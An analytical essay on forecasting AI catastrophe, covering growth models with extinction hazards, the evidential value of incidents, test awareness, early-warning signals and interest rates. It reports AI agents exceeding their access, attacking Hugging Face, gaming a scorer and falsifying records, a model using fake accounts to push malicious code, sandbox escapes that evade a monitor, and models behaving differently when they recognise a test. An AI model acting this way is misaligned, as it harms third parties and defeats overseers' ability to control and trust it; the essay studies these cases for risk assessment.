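Economic output could continue after human extinction, although the purple line on the Dallas chart is drawn as if it would stop. Machines that could run mines, power stations and factories without human help would have little reason to stop after taking control, so total output might follow the red line even if everyone were dead. People might also survive in comfort with no say over what the machines did. That would still be an existential catastrophe, but even output per person could soar.

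In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner argue that a true growth explosion is possible only after AI has taken over the main decisions, because slow human managers and politicians would otherwise hold the economy back. If they are right, an explosive rise in output would mean that people had already given up control, so it would come too late to serve as a warning. It also wouldn't show whether the AI's goals were good, since Growiec and Prettner expect the explosion whether the AI looks after people or makes something they have no use for.

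The claim that accelerating growth requires people to hand decisions to machines may be too strong. In Roodman's model, world output accelerates without such a handover, and a human government could approve a plan in general while machines handled the details. But people have an incentive to hand over decisions whenever slower competitors lose, so a boom and a loss of control could easily arrive together.

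### Growth models with a catastrophe term

Economists who study both outcomes add the danger as a separate quantity rather than reading it off the growth curve. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes the economy grow at a rate g of 10% a year but carries a constant hazard δ of ending humanity. After T years of using it, consumption is e^(gT) times its starting level, and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT).

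Jones asks how long people should accept this bargain. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States he puts a year of life at about $250,000 and consumption per person at $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. Using the AI for longer is worthwhile as long as

δ × v ≤ g

The left side is the expected loss of life, and the right side is the gain in consumption. As people get richer, another dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises until the extra consumption no longer justifies the risk. How fast v rises depends on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

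| Hazard per year | Risk aversion | Years of use | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 1% | 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times as high | 4% |
| 2% | 1 or 2 | 0 | Unchanged | 0% |

In Jones's calculation, with a 1% hazard and low risk aversion, the best choice is to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a 2% hazard, it is to switch the AI off at once, because 2% × 6 is more than the 10% growth rate. Jones calls both hazard values "completely made up". Growth data couldn't supply better ones, because in his model the economy grows by 10% a year under either hazard for as long as humanity survives. Two societies could therefore have identical statistics even though only one of them should keep the AI running.

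Growiec and Prettner let the hazard change over time. They write it as m(t), which makes the chance of surviving to time t

M(t) = e^(−∫m(s)ds), with the integral running from the takeover to time t

In the case closest to a threshold hazard, an AI has taken over and tries to maximise consumption, but its makers left something essential, such as breathable air, out of its goals. This does no harm at first, because the AI cannot produce the things it values without also providing air. When it invents a way to do so, M(t) drops from 1 to 0. Earlier figures on output or survival would not reveal the date of this drop, because the danger comes from a technology that does not exist yet.

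In another case the hazard rises with consumption, because growth brings pollution, new weapons or a loss of human purpose. The growth curve is then relevant to the danger, but not enough to estimate it. In one of Growiec and Prettner's formulas the hazard is ε × log C, where C is consumption compared with a starting level of 1. If log C rises by 0.2 a year and ε is 0.01, the hazard climbs by 0.2 percentage points a year, and the total risk over ten years is about 10%. If ε is 0.001, the total risk is about 1%. The growth curve is the same in both cases, so the modeller still has to choose ε. Growiec and Prettner write that there are no historical precedents, "or even close analogies", from which to infer the probabilities.

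### Why nuclear war is easier to estimate

A nuclear war would also end a growth trend without slowing it first. The American economy was growing normally during the Cuban missile crisis, so a chart of output drawn that October would have shown no danger. People who estimate the risk of nuclear war therefore don't use growth curves. They have two other kinds of evidence that are largely missing for AI.

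One difference between the two risks is how long the world has been exposed to them. Thousands of nuclear warheads have been ready for use for most of the past 81 years, and the ways a war could start have stayed roughly the same. A government might decide to attack, misread an alarm or lose control of a crisis. The years without a large nuclear war are therefore evidence about how likely one is. AI that could take over the world may not exist yet, so there may be no comparable years to count.

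Physics-based models of climate and crops also give at least rough limits on how much damage a nuclear war could do, but no model does that for a hostile AI.

The contrast between nuclear war and AI is weaker than it first appears. After 81 years without nuclear war, any annual risk up to about 3.7% is still plausible. We also can't tell from the peace alone whether leaders would never launch or just haven't yet faced a crisis in which they would. Only close calls give some evidence of which is true.

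The mechanism has not been very stable either. One country had nuclear weapons in 1945 and nine have them now, the last treaty limiting the largest arsenals has expired, and armed forces are starting to bring AI into their command systems. These changes make a year in the 1970s only partly comparable with 2026.

Nuclear war was once a threshold hazard. In 1938, centuries of records contained no nuclear attack, and they would have contained none whether or not nuclear bombs were possible. No graph of the power of explosives pointed to a bomb that could destroy a city. A few physicists recognized the danger from experiments on how uranium atoms split. In August 1939, six years before Hiroshima, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs.

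AI may eventually build up a track record of its own. If dangerous systems have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, five years of use without one would lower the estimated probability that the systems are dangerous from 10% to about 6%. But this works only if the systems stay much the same throughout. Developers now replace their best models every few months, and the safety record of earlier models is only partial evidence about more capable ones.

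## What else could give warning of an AI catastrophe?

A growth curve gives little warning because it could look the same whether or not a catastrophe was coming. Other evidence has to pass the same test, which Bayes' theorem expresses most simply in odds:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | catastrophe coming) / P(evidence | no catastrophe coming)

A 10% probability of catastrophe means odds of 1 to 9. Evidence that is three times as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when one is not raises those odds to 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%.

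### Smaller accidents

An AI accident that killed dozens of people would be hard to ignore. LEAP's experts put the chance of one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 at 62%, and its superforecasters put it at 70%. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed members of the public, who put it at 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that if such an event happens, there is a 25% chance it will come by 2031 and a 50% chance it will come by 2035. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% gives an overall chance of roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

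People who already expect a smaller AI accident shouldn't raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe much when one happens. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and a 62% chance of a smaller accident. If they then learn only that the accident has happened, they can't consistently raise their estimate for catastrophe above 5/62, or about 8%.

The kind of accident matters more than its size. If a faulty AI system shut down a power grid and 50 people died, that would show little about whether AI systems will seek power, because badly tested software can fail either way. An agent that hid its actions from its operators would be more informative, even if it did no damage.

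Damage measured in dollars is an even less specific warning. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to be catastrophic between 2025 and 2030. A million deaths or a loss of $100 billion could count as catastrophic. The risks included false information and unemployment, either of which could cost $100 billion without any system escaping human control.

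An accident can also make a catastrophe less likely if it leads to protective rules, as some LEAP forecasters expected. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10%, and an accident convinces them that it would be 25% if nobody reacted. If new rules then cut the risk by two-thirds, to about 8%, they should be less worried than before the accident.

Carlsmith and Soares disagreed about whether governments would react so well. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension shows that a government can act quickly against a leading model, but it is weaker evidence that a government would stop its own citizens from using a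 dangerous system or its own companies from building one.

### What the incidents of 2026 show

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what investigators learned from the agents' messages and written reasoning.

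The test's designers had mistakenly given many of the agents impossible tasks. These agents looked for ways to trick the automated scorer, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Agents joined in even though they recognised the attack was outside their assignment. They also tried to falsify their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small-scale fakes.

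The attack is some evidence for Carlsmith's third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use. If such an attack is three times more probable when that premise is true than when it is false, Carlsmith's 40% probability for the premise should rise to 67%. With his other numbers unchanged, his estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe would rise from about 5% to about 9%. The attack is weaker evidence for his fourth premise, because it did far less than a trillion dollars of damage, and it is little evidence about whether people would permanently lose control.

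One reader of an essay about the attack suggested that the agents were not rogue, only trying very hard to finish their tasks. That may be true, but it isn't very reassuring, because Carlsmith's argument requires only that breaking rules and gaining access help with some other goal, as these agents evidently expected.

In the essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, compares the attack with typical publicly known cases of cheating from six months earlier and says it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". There is no scale for measuring that distance, so the percentage is best read as an expression of alarm. She also expects that by about the end of February 2027, leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They might then recruit newer models and weaken the company's security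 as the company gave them more of its work.

Cotra also doubts that the next warning will be as clear. These agents tried to fool an automated scorer, and she thinks they could easily have focused on fooling people. If she is right, a drop in reported incidents could mean that models are either behaving better or hiding more.

### Why incidents do not give a hazard rate

The number of such incidents found depends on where people look, so it may not reflect how often they happen. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests, which found three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to outside systems. The search missed a fourth case, from January 2026, which the company found in August. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

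Four cases in 481 million is one in 120 million. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a much higher rate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access deliberately switched on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards switched off. In 9 of 43 runs, about one in five, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

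Neither rate describes AI in general, because most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access and the AISI test gave the model unusual freedom. The incidents are also not independent. All four of Anthropic's cases came from tests built by the same partner, and each happened because a mistake had connected the model to the internet. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident or as 700.

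Even with a perfect count of incidents, forecasters would also need to know the chance that an incident grows into a catastrophe. They face the same problem with nuclear close calls, but the weapons for a catastrophe already existed at the time of Petrov's false alarm. If today's agents could not defeat humanity however hard they tried, that chance was practically zero for each of the 2026 incidents. It may be much higher for a similar incident involving a future model, so multiplying the count by the chance would give a poor forecast.

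Investigating why an incident happened could reveal more than adding it to a count. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants answered, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, which is a long time given how quickly companies replace their models.

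### Measuring the models directly

Researchers can also test models before anything goes wrong. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use a second AI to monitor that reasoning, the actions, or both. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) examined how such oversight could weaken as models improved. By December, AISI's tests indicated that this was happening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

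*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving specified things out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

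In another experiment, AISI told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

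These results matter because they make other evidence less reliable. A monitor that raises no alarm is reassuring only if it would probably have caught a dangerous system. The results don't show that the models have bad goals, because a safe model could also get better at mental arithmetic or at following an instruction to escape.

The growth curves do help to forecast this problem. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models with lower pretraining loss are better at reasoning without writing it down. Falling loss therefore suggests that a model's goals will be harder to infer from what it writes, though it doesn't indicate what those goals are.

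### Can a model recognise a test?

A model that can recognise a test could behave well only during it. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous goals. Suppose also that a dangerous model misbehaves in half the tests it doesn't recognise and in none that it does, while a safe model passes every test. The table shows how reassuring it should be if a model passes ten tests.

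| Share of tests a dangerous model recognises | Chance that it passes all ten | Remaining chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 5.6% | 0.6% |
| 96% | 82% | 8.3% |

The last row probably exaggerates the problem, because a model can consider whether it is in a test without concluding that it is. But awareness seems to change behaviour in some cases. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice describes a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, which took only a couple of days, very tentative.

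Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Models did much better when they were given a correct description of what the test was for, and much worse when the description was wrong. This may explain peralice's result, since the added sentence hinted at what the benchmark measured.

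Test results would be easier to interpret if developers reported how much a model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to study Mythos 5.2, and found that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that the company gave little or no indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse. Newer models also behaved better than Mythos 5 when tested after the incident with the fake accounts, and Anthropic and AISI disagree about how much of the improvement to attribute to better training and how much to the models' awareness of being tested.

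### Slower recovery before a tipping point

Ecologists have a related problem, because a lake can look healthy until its food web suddenly changes. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviews evidence that many different systems behave similarly before such a shift.

A ball in a bowl illustrates the idea. If the sides are steep, the ball returns quickly after a nudge. If the bowl slowly flattens, the ball still rests at the bottom but takes longer to return, which researchers call "critical slowing down". When the bowl is almost flat, a small nudge can send the ball away for good.

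In a simple model, x is a system's distance from its normal state, and each step follows the rule

next x = r × x + random shock

Here r is the share of a disturbance that remains after one step. As the system approaches the tipping point, r approaches 1, so disturbances last longer and pile up. The variance of x, which measures how widely x fluctuates, is 1/(1 − r²) times the variance of the shocks, so it grows as r approaches 1.

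| r | Steps for a disturbance to halve | Variance compared with that of the shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 times |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 times |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 times |

The average of x stays at zero throughout, so a trend line would show nothing unusual. The warning is in the fluctuations around it.

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes an experiment in which researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years, using a neighbouring lake for comparison. The warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

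These signs depend on a gradual loss of stability. *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments* (2010) argues that whether anyone can foresee a population's extinction depends on what is causing its decline. A worsening environment can push the population towards a tipping point and slow its recovery from shocks. There would be no such sign before an asteroid strike, because a large enough shock can wipe out even a population that recovers quickly from smaller ones.

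An AI that waited until it was strong enough to take over would be more like the asteroid. The economy could recover from recessions as quickly as ever until the day the AI acted. A gradual loss of control might look more like the lake, if institutions took longer and longer to notice and correct mistakes by the AI systems they relied on. Someone could track these delays. Anthropic, for example, found its January incident about seven months later. But a single delay can't show a trend, nobody has shown that human control over AI has this kind of tipping point, and there is no similar world without AI to use for comparison.

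### Interest rates

Investors have money at stake, so market prices might reveal what they expect from AI. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) looks for evidence in real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation. People who expect AI to make them much richer will want to borrow and spend some of that wealth now, while those who expect it to kill them have little reason to save. In both cases more people want to borrow and fewer want to lend, so real interest rates should rise.

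A standard economic formula shows why the two expectations can look identical:

r = ρ + γg + δ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, δ is the expected annual chance of extinction, and γ is risk aversion, as in Jones's model. Suppose ρ is 1% and γ is 1. With normal growth of 2% and no extinction risk, the interest rate is 3%. It is 11% if people expect 10% growth and no extinction risk, and also if they expect normal growth and an 8% annual chance of extinction.

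Bostrom objects to betting on human extinction because the winner could never collect. Borrowing avoids this problem, since the borrower gets the money first. But few people may behave as the formula assumes. Banks don't lend large sums to people who plan to spend everything before the world ends, and many people would keep saving in case they survived. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also objects that "economic growth" is not a single thing. If AI made software almost free but left housing scarce, for example, people might not feel rich enough to borrow much more.

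Share prices might help distinguish the two expectations. In the simplest model, a share's price is its annual dividend divided by r − g. The table applies this formula to the same three cases, then repeats them with γ equal to 2.

| What people expect | Interest rate if γ = 1 | Price ÷ dividend | Interest rate if γ = 2 | Price ÷ dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal growth | 3% | 100 | 5% | 33 |
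| AI boom | 11% | 100 | 21% | 9 |
| AI doom | 11% | 11 | 13% | 9 |

If γ is 1, share prices collapse when investors fear extinction but not when they hope for a boom. If γ is 2, share prices fall equally in both cases. Someone who knew γ could compare interest rates with share prices to work out which outcome investors expected, but economists disagree about its value.

When Chow and colleagues first made their argument, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either investors were right not to expect transformative AI within that time, or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. Low rates are consistent with both, because they reflect only what investors believe. If an AI were hiding its intentions, investors would know no more about them than anyone else.
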